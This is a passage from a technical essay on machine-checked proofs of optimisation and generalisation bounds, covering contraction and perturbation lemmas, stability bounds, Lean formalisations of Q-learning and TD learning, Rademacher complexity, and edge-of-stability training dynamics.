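On paper, a mismatch between one lemma's conclusion and the next one's hypothesis is easy to miss. In the descent lemma, L bounds how fast the gradient changes. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses L for a bound on the gradient's length. Someone who carries a value of L from one formula to the other gets a meaningless number, although both formulas look right. In Lean the two conditions are different formal statements, so Lean rejects a proof of one where a lemma requires the other.

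The order of "for every" and "with high probability" also matters. Suppose we label ten inputs by coin flips and consider 1,024 classifiers, one for each possible pattern of ten answers. A classifier picked before the flips gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024. So for every classifier, the probability of at least one error is above 99.9%. But the probability that every classifier makes an error is zero, because one of them always matches all ten labels. That classifier's accuracy on new coin flips is still 50%. Training uses the labels to pick the classifier, so a theorem about training needs a bound that holds for all the classifiers at once.

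Failure probabilities and tolerances both add up along a chain of lemmas. If two lemmas each fail with probability at most 1%, both hold with probability at least 98%, but with a hundred such lemmas this lower bound falls to zero. *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem* (Neri and Powell, 2024) shows how to combine bounds for random processes that settle down over time. Its bound φ(λ, ε) limits how many stretches of a run must be examined to find one in which the process moves by less than ε, except with probability λ. For the sum of two processes with bounds φ and ψ, the combined bound is φ(λ/2, ε/2) + ψ(λ/2, ε/2). The bound for a product requires an additional hypothesis that limits the size of each process.

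This kind of general rule can give a looser bound than necessary. For a non-negative process that never rises on average and whose expected starting value is below K, the bound is a constant times (K/(λε))². Halving both λ and ε multiplies this bound by 16, and adding the bounds for two such processes brings the factor to 32. But if both processes depend on the same history, their sum is also a process of this kind, with K doubled, so applying the bound directly to the sum multiplies it by only 4. A chain of general lemmas often gives a much weaker constant than a proof written for the specific case.

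It is also hard to keep hundreds of lemmas consistent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *LeanMarathon* that when AI agents formalise whole research papers, a small change to a definition can break distant proofs, and a wrongly formalised intermediate lemma can leave later proofs correct but irrelevant to the target. In their system, one agent's only job is to compare the hypotheses, quantifiers, definitions and conclusion of each target theorem with the source, and large-scale proving starts after it approves. The system completed all seven target theorems from two papers, with 258 lemmas and theorems. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

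### Errors at every step

Banach's theorem assumes that every step applies the map T exactly. Rounding and estimated gradients violate this assumption from the first step. A short lemma, the *perturbation bound*, extends the argument to inexact steps.

Let T be a contraction with factor q and fixed point x*. Suppose the run follows x_{k+1} = T(x_k) + e_k, where no error e_k is longer than δ, and write d_k for the distance from x_k to x*. Since T(x*) = x*,

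d_{k+1} ≤ ‖T(x_k) − T(x*)‖ + ‖e_k‖ ≤ q·d_k + δ.

Applying this k times gives

d_k ≤ qᵏd₀ + δ(1 + q + … + qᵏ⁻¹) ≤ qᵏd₀ + δ/(1 − q).

So each old error shrinks at every later step, and the total never exceeds δ/(1 − q). With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that bound is 0.1, ten times a single error. A run that starts at distance 1 is within 0.11 of the fixed point after 44 steps. The bound can't be lowered without further assumptions, since with T(x) = 0.9x and an error of +0.01 at every step, x converges to 0.1.

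When q = 1, old errors do not shrink and the sum is kδ, which grows without limit. Without its penalty, the earlier quadratic example has a factor of 1 for u. An error of 0.01 in the same direction at every step moves u by 100 over 10,000 steps. The loss stays the same, but two runs with different errors can end up any distance apart.

For gradient descent with a step size η of at most 1/L, the factor is q = 1 − ημ. If the gradient is wrong by at most g, each step is wrong by at most ηg, and the limit on the run's eventual distance from the minimum is ηg/(ημ) = g/μ. The step size cancels, so smaller steps do not reduce this limit. With μ = 0.01, gradient errors of 0.001 can keep a run 0.1 away from the minimum indefinitely.

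The perturbation bound allows for the worst case, in which all errors point the same way, whereas random errors partly cancel. In the noisy quadratic example, u fluctuated with a standard deviation of about 0.23, but the bound is 1 if each gradient error is exactly plus or minus 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, no δ limits all of them, so the lemma does not apply.

### From contraction to new data

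Let ℓ(w; z) be the loss of a model with parameters w on one example z. The *training loss* is the average of ℓ over the n examples in the dataset, and the *test loss* is the expected value of ℓ on a fresh example from the same source. The difference between them is the *generalisation gap*.

Uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002, connects this gap with contraction. A training procedure is *uniformly stable* with constant ε if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's expected loss on any example by at most ε. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that the exact minimum of a regularised loss has this property under certain conditions. Hardt and colleagues proved it for the models that stochastic gradient descent reaches.

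Stability limits the gap by a swapping argument. Suppose we replace the i-th training example zᵢ with a fresh example z′ and train a second model on the new dataset. All the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, so the second model's expected loss on z′ equals the original model's expected loss on zᵢ, which is part of the original model's expected training loss. The original model was not trained on z′, so its loss on z′ is a test loss. By stability, the two models' expected losses on z′ differ by at most ε. Averaging over i shows that the expected training and test losses also differ by at most ε.

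The perturbation bound supplies ε. Suppose the gradient of each example's loss has length at most G. If two datasets differ in one example, the gradients of their training losses differ by at most 2G/n at every point. A step on one dataset is therefore a step on the other with an error of at most 2ηG/n. Start both runs at the same point, so that d₀ = 0, and let q = 1 − ημ. The distance between the runs never exceeds

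(2ηG/n)/(ημ) = 2G/(μn),

however long they continue. The loss on any example changes by at most G times the distance moved, so ε = 2G²/(μn).

That derivation uses the full gradient, but the same bound holds for the expected distance under SGD with one random example per step. If the two runs make the same random choices, then with probability 1 − 1/n they pick an example that both datasets contain, and the step brings them closer. With probability 1/n they pick the example that differs, which adds at most 2ηG to the distance. The average addition per step is therefore at most 2ηG/n, as before.

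With G = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000, the bound on the expected gap is 2/(0.01 × 1,000,000) = 0.0002. The table lists every assumption this bound depends on.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution | swapping z′ and zᵢ |
| Each example's loss, including any penalty, is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth, and the step size is constant and at most 1/L | every step contracts by 1 − ημ |
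| Each example's gradient has length at most G | the 2ηG jump, and turning distance into loss |
| The parameters stay in a closed, bounded, convex set, and the procedure moves them to the nearest point of the set whenever a step leaves it | a finite G can exist |
| Both runs start at the same point, and the order of examples does not depend on their content | d₀ = 0, and the 1/n chance |

The assumptions contradict each other unless the set is bounded, because a strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit far from its minimum, and no finite G can bound its gradient everywhere. With G = 1 and μ = 0.01, the set can be at most 2G/μ = 200 across. This restriction need not exclude the minimum. If the only source of strong convexity is the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², and the unpenalised losses are non-negative and equal 1 at w = 0, the minimum lies within √(2/μ), or about 14, of the origin. Moving each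 point that leaves a convex set back to the nearest point in it never increases the distance between points, so the contraction still holds.

The theorem bounds only the average of a signed difference. A model that ignores its training data has an expected gap of exactly zero. But if its losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, its training loss on a million examples typically differs from its test loss by about 0.001, five times the bound above. A safety argument about one model needs a bound that holds with high probability, which this theorem doesn't give.

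If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, q is 1 and the differences accumulate. Hardt and colleagues' bound is then 2G²/n times the sum of the step sizes. With G = 1, a million examples and a constant step size of 0.1, the bound is 0.0002 after 1,000 steps and 0.2 after a million, which is about one pass through the data. Without convexity, one step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηL. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound if the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the step size at step t is at most c/t. With c = 0.1, L = 10 and G = 1, this bound is about 0.003 after ten million steps. However, steps that small move the parameters by at most about 1.7 in total.

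A small gap is useful only if the training loss is also low, so the argument needs another lemma to bound the *optimisation error*, the amount by which the final training loss exceeds its minimum. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected test loss is at most the best achievable test loss (including the penalty, if there is one) plus the expected optimisation error plus ε. The bounds on optimisation error and stability must be for the same procedure. Optlib's gradient descent theorems assume exact gradients and no boundary, so they don't bound the optimisation error of SGD on a bounded set. Its proximal gradient theorem also assumes exact gradients. Moving back into a set is a kind of proximal step, but the theorem requires h to be continuous, and the h that represents a hard boundary is not.

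### Q-learning and linear TD in Lean

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, by Shangtong Zhang, combines a longer chain of lemmas into a machine-checked proof that two algorithms that learn by trial and error converge. *Q-learning* keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 per step. After each action, it moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. *Linear temporal-difference (TD) learning* estimates the discounted future reward from each state under a fixed policy, using a weighted sum of the state's features.

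Both algorithms learn from one long sequence of states, and each state depends on the one before. Dvoretzky's theorem requires the errors in the updates to average to zero given the past, but because of this dependence they do not. Much of the chain of lemmas deals with this problem.

Suppose a system has two states, A and B. From A it stays put with probability 0.9, and from B it moves to A with probability 0.2. Whatever the current state, the next one is A with probability at least 0.2 and B with probability at least 0.1, so 30% of the probability is distributed the same way from either state. This property is called *minorisation*. Zhang first proves that every finite Markov chain has it after some number N of steps, provided that every state can be reached from every other (*irreducible*) and that returns to a state do not follow a fixed cycle (*aperiodic*).

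Minorisation implies contraction. Two different probability forecasts for the current state agree on 30% of the probability after one step, so the difference between them is at most 0.7 of what it was. The one-step map acts on probability distributions, which form a complete metric space, so it has exactly one fixed point by Banach's theorem. This fixed point is the *stationary distribution*, which is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B in the example.

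That step leaves a small gap, because in general only N steps taken together contract, while a stationary distribution must stay the same after one step. Let P be the map for one step and π the unique fixed point of Pᴺ. Then Pᴺ(P(π)) = P(Pᴺ(π)) = P(π), so P(π) is also a fixed point of Pᴺ. By uniqueness, P(π) = π.

Contraction also gives *mixing*, meaning that forecasts from any starting state approach the stationary distribution at a geometric rate. In the example, less than 3% of the initial difference remains after ten steps. Zhang uses mixing to handle the dependence between samples. The proof groups the updates into blocks and splits the total update in each block into three parts: the average update under the stationary distribution, an error that averages zero given everything before the block, and a remainder. The remainder comes from imperfect mixing and from changes in the estimates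 during the block, and it is at most a constant times the square of the block's total step size.

Next the proof needs a measure of distance to the target that the average update reduces. For linear TD, squared length works. For Q-learning, the average update is a contraction only when distance means the largest difference between any two matching table entries. The argument needs a smooth distance, and this one has corners, so Zhang replaces it with the p-norm, (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches the largest |xᵢ| as p grows. The p-norm works when γ′n^(1/p) < 1, where γ′ is the contraction factor and n is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 equally visited pairs and γ = 0.9, γ′ is 0.999 and p must exceed about 4,600. Proving convergence only requires that some p works, but deriving an explicit rate from this proof would require tracking such constants.

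Let z_n be the squared distance to the target at the start of block n. The lemmas so far combine into

E[z_{n+1} | past] ≤ (1 − T_n)z_n + C·T_n²,

where C is a constant and the T_n, which are proportional to the step sizes, have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. This is the perturbation recursion again, with q = 1 − T_n and δ = C·T_n². The factor q creeps up to 1, but δ/(1 − q) = C·T_n goes to zero. A special case of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem, which Zhang also proves in Lean, concludes that z_n converges to 0 with probability 1. Another set of inequalities extends this from the block boundaries to the steps in between.

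The final theorem for Q-learning assumes finitely many states and actions, and a fixed policy under which the chain of state-action pairs is irreducible and aperiodic. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Under these assumptions, the Q-table converges to the optimal Q-table with probability 1. For linear TD, the features must also be linearly independent, and the weights converge to the point where the average update is zero. That point gives the true values only if the features can represent them.

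These limits exclude most reinforcement learning in current use. A learner normally changes its behaviour as its estimates improve, so the chain of states changes along with the table. Zhang expects that supporting such algorithms would require major changes to the framework. The restriction on ν is less fundamental, because it comes from how the proof chooses its blocks. When samples are independent, Zhang's theorems allow any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions.

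Combining lemmas can take a lot of work. Another researcher, Chevallier, had formalised Dvoretzky's theorem and thought that a proof for Q-learning was then very close. Zhang disagrees, because the theorem assumes that the step sizes each table entry receives have an infinite sum with probability 1, and someone would have to prove this from the behaviour of the chain. In Zhang's own proof, a formula for the expected update given the past took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project, although a human reader would accept it at a glance. Mathlib defines such expectations abstractly, so the proof had to show that the definition agrees with the familiar sum.

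Neither theorem gives a number of steps after which the estimates are good enough. Neri and Powell point out that the full Robbins-Siegmund theorem cannot, because it covers processes that converge arbitrarily slowly. In *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes*, Neri, Pischke and Powell (2025) identify extra inputs that make a rate possible. These include a limit on the accumulated relative errors, a function that gives how soon the remaining noise becomes small, and a limit on the wait until the expected distance next falls below a given level. In the simplest case, once their formula puts the expected distance below 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, there is at least a 99% chance that the distance stays below 0.1 from that step onwards. They conjecture that with these results in a proof assistant, rates could be generated automatically from formalised convergence proofs.

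### Bounds that ignore the training procedure

A stability proof has to follow the training procedure step by step. The alternative is to bound the gap for every model that training could produce. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) did this for actual neural networks with MLCert, a system written in Coq.

Their chain has two links. Hoeffding's inequality covers one model chosen before seeing the data. The probability that its accuracy on m independent examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²m). Adding up this probability over all possible models gives a bound for whichever one training picks:

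probability of a gap above ε ≤ (number of models) × exp(−2ε²m).

The number of models is finite because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. Bagnall and Stewart used TensorFlow to train networks with ten hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from 240,000 examples. One network used 2 bits per weight and 15,944 bits in total, so there are 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴ possible networks. Setting the bound to one in a billion gives ε = 0.152. The network got 92.5% of its training examples right, so the guarantee is that its true accuracy is at least 77%.

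A second network with 16-bit weights is more accurate, at 95.8%, but it has 127,104 bits, so its ε is 0.429 and the guarantee falls to 53%. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, an ε of 0.1 would require more than 500 billion independent examples. Bagnall and Stewart call the approach unrealistic for networks with many more parameters than examples.

Hoeffding's inequality alone, applied to 40,000 test examples not used in training, gave much better guarantees. For both networks ε is 0.016, and the guaranteed accuracies are 91% and 94%. The bound no longer depends on the number of models, but the argument now assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the network.

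The checked theorem bounds the probability that a random dataset leads to a network with a large gap, but it does not include the 77% figure. Because the theorem treats training as an arbitrary function from datasets to parameters, it requires no proof about TensorFlow's code, whereas a stability proof would require one. The 92.5% figure comes from unverified scripts that load the images and count correct answers. The Coq development also takes two textbook inequalities as axioms, along with basic facts about vectors and floating-point numbers. Even so, this is one of the few arguments that connect a checked inequality to a number for a trained network.

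Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues criticise the restriction to finitely many parameter values in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025). Any program that runs on a computer meets this restriction, but counting the values ignores that many of them give nearly identical models. *Rademacher complexity* measures the variety of a class of functions more directly. Each training example is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the best correlation between the signs and the outputs of any function in the class, averaged over all sign patterns. The 1,024 classifiers from the coin-flip example, with their answers written as ±1, include a perfect match for every pattern, so their complexity is 1. A single classifier on the same ten inputs has a complexity of about 0.25.

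Sonoda and colleagues' Lean proof first shows that the largest gap over the whole class is, on average, at most twice the complexity R. It then shows that if all the functions stay between −b and b, changing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its average, completes the chain:

probability that the largest gap is at least 2R + ε ≤ exp(−ε²n/(2b²)).

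For example, with R = 0.001, b = 1 and a million examples, there is a 99% probability that every function in the class has a gap below about 0.005. This bound is 25 times the figure from stability, but it holds with high probability and for all functions at once, so it covers whichever one training produces. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Sonoda and colleagues prove that R falls in proportion to 1/√n.

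The formalisation also exposed a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit. The largest of uncountably many random quantities may have no well-defined probability distribution, so the Lean theorem requires either a countable class of functions or one whose functions vary continuously with parameters that a countable set can approximate. Different parts of the theory also define Rademacher complexity slightly differently, with or without an absolute value. The library keeps both definitions and includes lemmas that relate them.

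A bound over the whole class is often loose, because a sensible training procedure ends up near the best function and most of the class doesn't matter. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalises *localisation*, which gives a tighter bound by measuring complexity only within some distance of the best function. In regression with 100 coefficients and a million examples, a whole-class argument typically gives an excess error of order √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, and a localised one gives 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. The researchers planned the proofs and split them into lemmas, and Claude wrote the Lean under supervision. This took about 500 hours and produced some 30,000 lines without `sorry` or added axioms.

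Two chains of lemmas combine to bound the error of least-squares regression, including ordinary linear regression and a version that limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. One chain proves an inequality that limits how far a function of many independent Gaussian variables strays from its average, provided the function does not change too quickly. The other proves Dudley's theorem, which bounds the complexity of a class of functions by counting how many small balls it takes to cover it. The resulting error rates are close to the best any method can achieve. One lemma in the Gaussian chain requires g²·log(g²) to have a finite integral for the function g it is applied to. The prose version beside it omits this condition, so anyone who builds on the Lean lemma has to prove that as well.

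## Do the hypotheses hold when real models are trained?

The descent lemma requires an L-smooth loss and a step size below 2/L, and contraction also requires the loss, including any penalty, to curve upwards in every direction. Both assume exact or unbiased gradients and a loss function that doesn't change during training. Ordinary neural network training usually works even though it violates most of these hypotheses.

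### A network with two parameters

A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, has the loss f(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)². The minima are the points where uv = 1, and they form a curve. At each minimum, the curvature is zero along the curve and u² + v² across it, which is 2 at u = v = 1 but about 100 at u = 10, v = 0.1. The curvature has no upper limit, so no single L bounds it, even for this simple network.

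The proof of the descent lemma uses smoothness only on the straight line from one set of parameters to the next. So a smoothness bound along the path of the run would be enough, and researchers can measure whether real runs have a low enough bound.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with a fixed step size η by full-batch gradient descent, which computes the exact gradient over the whole training set. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they call the *sharpness*. Any L valid along the path must be at least as large as the sharpness.

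One of the networks Cohen and colleagues trained had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the parameters then began to swing back and forth in the direction of greatest curvature, further each time. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. On a parabola the run would have diverged, but here the loss began falling again, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. They named this regime the *edge of stability*.

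The step size η sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. Cutting η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately start to rise again, and it stopped only at the new threshold. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, in a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and with both Polyak momentum, which raises the threshold, and Nesterov momentum, which lowers it. The sharpness rose less in very wide networks and on easy tasks.

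An engineer could satisfy the hypothesis by taking smaller steps, but training can then be very slow. When VGG, a standard image classifier, was trained on all of CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold would require η < 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, which lowers the threshold to 12.5, training took 329 steps.

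At the edge of stability, L is at least 2/η, so the descent lemma no longer guarantees that the loss falls at each step. The loss does rise at some steps of these runs, so no true theorem that covers them can conclude that it always falls. Training can still succeed even when the loss sometimes rises.

### How a run recovers

The two-parameter network shows how a run can recover. Let e = uv − 1 be its error. A gradient step replaces u with u − ηev and v with v − ηeu, and some algebra gives

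new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u² − v²).

The minima with a large u² − v² are the sharp ones, so a run that overshoots moves towards flatter minima. For example, when η = 0.1, the sharpness threshold is 20, and a run that starts at u = 5, v = 0.21 has a sharpness of about 25. The loss rises at each of the first 12 steps, from 0.001 to more than 8, while u² − v² falls from 25 to 19. Three steps later, u² − v² is below 13. The nearby minima are now flat enough for this step size, and by step 17 the loss is below 0.003 and falling towards zero.

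This run ends at a sharpness of about 13, well below 20. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a gap is common in two-layer networks, whereas the sharpness of deep networks ends just below 2/η. The paper constructs a simple function for which the sharpness also ends just below 2/η, and proves this for a large region of starting points.

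For general losses, the best current description is the *central flow*, from Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. Suppose the run oscillates around a point w, and is currently displaced by x in the sharpest direction s. If S(w) is the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇f(w) + xS(w)s + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term changes sign with x, so it averages out over the oscillation. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. Oscillating therefore has the side effect of gradient descent on the sharpness itself. If σ² is the average of x², the smoothed path follows

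dw/dt = −η(∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)).

Cohen and colleagues choose σ² to hold the sharpness at exactly 2/η. This is equivalent to removing the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness. The loss along the smoothed path falls steadily, even when the actual run's loss goes up and down.

In tests on six architectures, all small and trained on full batches, the central flow generally stayed close to the actual parameters and predicted the smoothed loss curve. It is less accurate at large step sizes and for networks whose formulas have sharp corners, such as those that use ReLU. It doesn't yet cover momentum or minibatches. *Rod Flow* (2026) and *Edge Flow* (2026) are alternative models. Edge Flow has a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, so it reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and swings back, which the central flow leaves out. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow,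 and the Edge Coupling* (2026) brings several of these models together.

None of this can replace the descent lemma in a proof assistant yet, because the central flow comes from a heuristic argument. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives it for losses of the form g + εh, where g is a steep valley and εh is a gentle slope along the valley floor, in the limit as ε goes to zero. Berthier calls his results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, since his method does not prove convergence or bound the error. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and he gives artificial examples where it does not. An earlier paper by Damian and others contains a proof, but it requires extra conditions and covers only a single unstable direction, while networks often have several.

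### Adaptive optimisers and language models

RMSProp is Adam without momentum, and divides each parameter's step in the same way. Its stability therefore depends on the curvature after this rescaling. The threshold for η times the rescaled curvature is 2, and the central-flow experiments found that this product settles around 2. RMSProp reaches the threshold even on a fixed parabola, because the divisor shrinks with the gradient and the effective step grows. Choosing a small η therefore does not keep the effective step size below 2/L. Other papers from 2026 study the same question for Adam (*Adam at the Edge of Stability*), for Muon (*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*) and for descent under other measures of length (*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*).

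In the largest study of language models, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 43 to 787 million parameters with AdamW and examined over 3,000 checkpoints (saved states) from more than 100 runs. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, added just enough of a penalty to cancel any negative curvature, and simulated training on this substitute at various step sizes. At many checkpoints, training on the substitute was stable at the step size used in the real run but diverged at a slightly larger one. This pattern disappeared after a large enough cut in the step size and did not occur in runs with small batches. The step-size hypothesis may well hold late in training, then, because engineers usually reduce the step size by that point.

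The same study's results are less favorable to contraction. All the runs had directions of negative curvature, even after Cai and colleagues counted AdamW's weight decay as a penalty. After the first phase of training, this negative curvature was at most a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature. Contraction requires a penalty strong enough to cancel the negative curvature. For plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, a ratio of a tenth means that the penalty must shrink every parameter by 20% at each step, and a ratio of a hundredth still requires 2%. AdamW with a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks them by 0.01% per step.

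Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, are more optimistic about simple models of the loss. They saved checkpoints from a 150-million-parameter language model and continued training from each one on a convex quadratic substitute for the loss. From late checkpoints, the substitute predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for up to a tenth of the run. From checkpoints in the first half, it failed within about 2% of the run. The substitute is convex because they drop the part of the Hessian that can be negative, so its success does not show that the real loss is convex.

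They also disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. After varying both the batch size and the step size, they concluded that most language-model training is at the edge of stability whatever the batch size. The cause is curvature with large batches, as in the full-batch experiments, and mainly sampling noise with small ones.

### Gradients from samples

The noisy versions of the lemmas require gradient estimates that are unbiased given the past. Drawing fresh random examples at every step satisfies this requirement, but many training programs instead shuffle the dataset and work through it in order. If the dataset has only two examples, the second gradient is no longer random once the first example has been used.

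Clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, can do more damage. Suppose the gradient estimate is 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, with an average of 0.1. Clipping every estimate to length 1 changes the average to −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

Even unbiased gradient estimates don't guarantee that the expected loss falls. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues also ran SGD and found that it adapts to its settings much as full-batch descent does. Some updates raised the expected training loss and others lowered it, although a smaller step or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently.

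### When the objective moves

In reinforcement learning, a model (the *policy*) produces outputs and receives rewards for them, and training makes the well-rewarded outputs more likely. Each update therefore changes the data for the next one. But if the reward function is fixed, the expected reward is still a fixed function of the parameters, and outputs from the current policy can give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. If the expected reward is also smooth, the noisy descent lemma could apply to its negative.

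But generating outputs takes a lot of compute, so engineers often take several steps on each batch. After the first step, the outputs come from an outdated policy, and the loss on them is only a stand-in for the expected reward. Suppose the policy produces a certain harmful output with probability 0.1%. About 90% of batches of 100 outputs won't include it, and the loss on those batches doesn't depend on its reward, so an update can lower the loss and still make the harmful output more common.

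The reward can change too, for example when engineers retrain the model that assigns it, or when the policy competes against other learners. Suppose each step lowers the current loss as the descent lemma requires, but the change of objective before the next step can raise the loss by up to v. Over K steps, the decreases can then total up to f₀(x₀) − f_low + Kv, where f₀ is the first objective and f_low is a lower bound on all the objectives. In the earlier example with L = 10, η = 0.1, a starting loss of 5 and 10,000 steps, the bound on the smallest squared gradient was 0.01. With v = 0.001, the bound is 0.03, and it stays above 0.02 however long training continues.

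Some algorithms also compute their targets from their own estimates, so the objective moves even when the policy and rewards are fixed. Suppose a learner estimates the value of state A as w and of state B as 2w, where A leads to B and there are no rewards, so the correct w is 0. If the learner updates only from A, with a discount factor of 0.9, temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for A towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. The update brings the estimate closer to its current target but moves the target further away, so w keeps growing. The Lean theorem for linear TD avoids this problem because its data come from one long run under the policy, which also visits B, and updates from B move w back towards 0.

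### Smoothness that grows with the gradient

One reply to these failures is to weaken the smoothness hypothesis. In 2020 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed letting the curvature grow with the gradient:

largest curvature at x ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖.

For example, x⁴ has curvature 12x², so it is not L-smooth for any L, but it satisfies this condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1. The loss then falls if the step size is a small enough multiple of 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖), which is close to what clipping does. At x = 10 the gradient is 4,000, so a fixed step size of 0.01 moves x to −30, but a step size of 1/(16 + 4,000) moves it to about 9.

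Using the weaker condition requires establishing a second constant and taking shorter steps wherever the gradient is large. The two-parameter network fails even this condition, because its gradient is zero at every minimum while the curvature there has no upper limit. Cohen and colleagues point out that the resulting convergence theorem still implies that the loss falls at every step, so it cannot cover a run at the edge of stability.

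### Checking each step after taking it

A training program can also compute the loss after each step and accept the step only if the loss has fallen by enough. Line search does this with the Armijo test. Zhang and Shum prove in Lean that a step that passes the test lowers the loss, provided that it goes downhill and that the step size and c₁ are positive. This lemma has no smoothness hypothesis. If K steps of gradient descent with step sizes η₀, η₁, … all pass, adding up the decreases gives

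smallest ‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ (f(x₀) − f_low) / (c₁(η₀ + … + η_{K−1})).

With c₁ = 0.5, a starting loss of 5, a floor of 0 and 10,000 accepted steps that average 0.1, the bound is 0.01. The descent lemma gave the same bound for L = 10, but this one doesn't require knowing L. However, the step sizes come from the run's log, so the bound can be computed only after the run. A smoothness constant guarantees in advance that the test will accept steps above a certain size, and Zhang and Shum's version of Zoutendijk's theorem still assumes such a constant. The check also covers only one run, so it can't show that two runs would end up close together, as contraction does.

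The Lean proof that Zhang and Shum's executable search is correct also assumes that the test results are correct. Lean has no general procedure for deciding which of two real numbers is larger, so the search takes those results as input. In practice, they would come from rounded arithmetic.

Checking the full loss also takes a lot of compute. In the largest-batch run by Meterez and colleagues, each step used about a million tokens from a dataset of three billion. Computing a loss without its gradient takes roughly a third of the compute of a training step on the same data, so checking the loss on the whole dataset would take about a thousand times as much compute as one step.

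Checking the loss on the minibatch takes little compute but guarantees much less. Suppose two examples have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², and training starts at x = 0, where their average is lowest. A step on the first example with η = 0.5 moves x to 0.5. The loss on that example falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so the step passes the check, but the average over both rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A separate random sample could bound the change in the full loss with high probability. But applying Hoeffding's inequality would require a limit on how much the loss on any one example can change, which someone would also have to establish.

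Rejecting every step that raises the loss may also slow training down. In the 2021 experiments, setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness lowered the loss at every step, but a fixed step size did much better even though it often raised the loss. Non-monotone line searches, such as those using the Grippo condition, allow some increases. The Grippo condition compares the new loss with the highest of the last few losses instead of the latest one. Zhang and Shum's Lean definition lets the user supply any reference value, so a step that raises the loss by any amount can pass if that value is high enough. Anyone who relies on the condition has to check where the reference values came from.

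If a safety argument only needs to show that one finished model has a low training loss, the simplest check is to compute that loss once at the end of training. This requires no assumptions about how training went. The lemmas are useful for predictions about runs that haven't happened yet and for claims about many runs at once.

### Measured and proved hypotheses

A measurement can refute the smoothness hypothesis much more easily than confirm it. For a given step size η, a single direction with curvature above 2/η shows that L is too large. Confirming the hypothesis requires ruling out every such direction at every point on the path. The usual algorithms search for the direction of greatest curvature and return the highest value found, so they can miss a higher one. Cai and colleagues examined an average of about 30 checkpoints per run, with thousands of steps between them.

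Measuring curvature on a minibatch can also mislead, because the lowest curvature of a single batch is, on average, lower than that of the full loss. Suppose one batch has curvatures 1 and −1 in two directions, and another has −1 and 1. Each batch has a direction of negative curvature, but their average has zero curvature in both directions. To avoid this bias, Cai and colleagues developed a method that estimates the lowest curvature of the full loss.

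A proof covers every point in a region, but it usually requires a much larger constant. If u and v in the two-parameter network both stay between −6 and 6, the curvature is at most 3 × 6² + 1 = 109, which requires η < 0.018. The sharpness at the starting point u = 5, v = 0.21 was 25, which would allow steps four times as long. The proof would also have to show that the run never leaves the region. For deep networks, bounds of this kind multiply from layer to layer and soon become too large to use.

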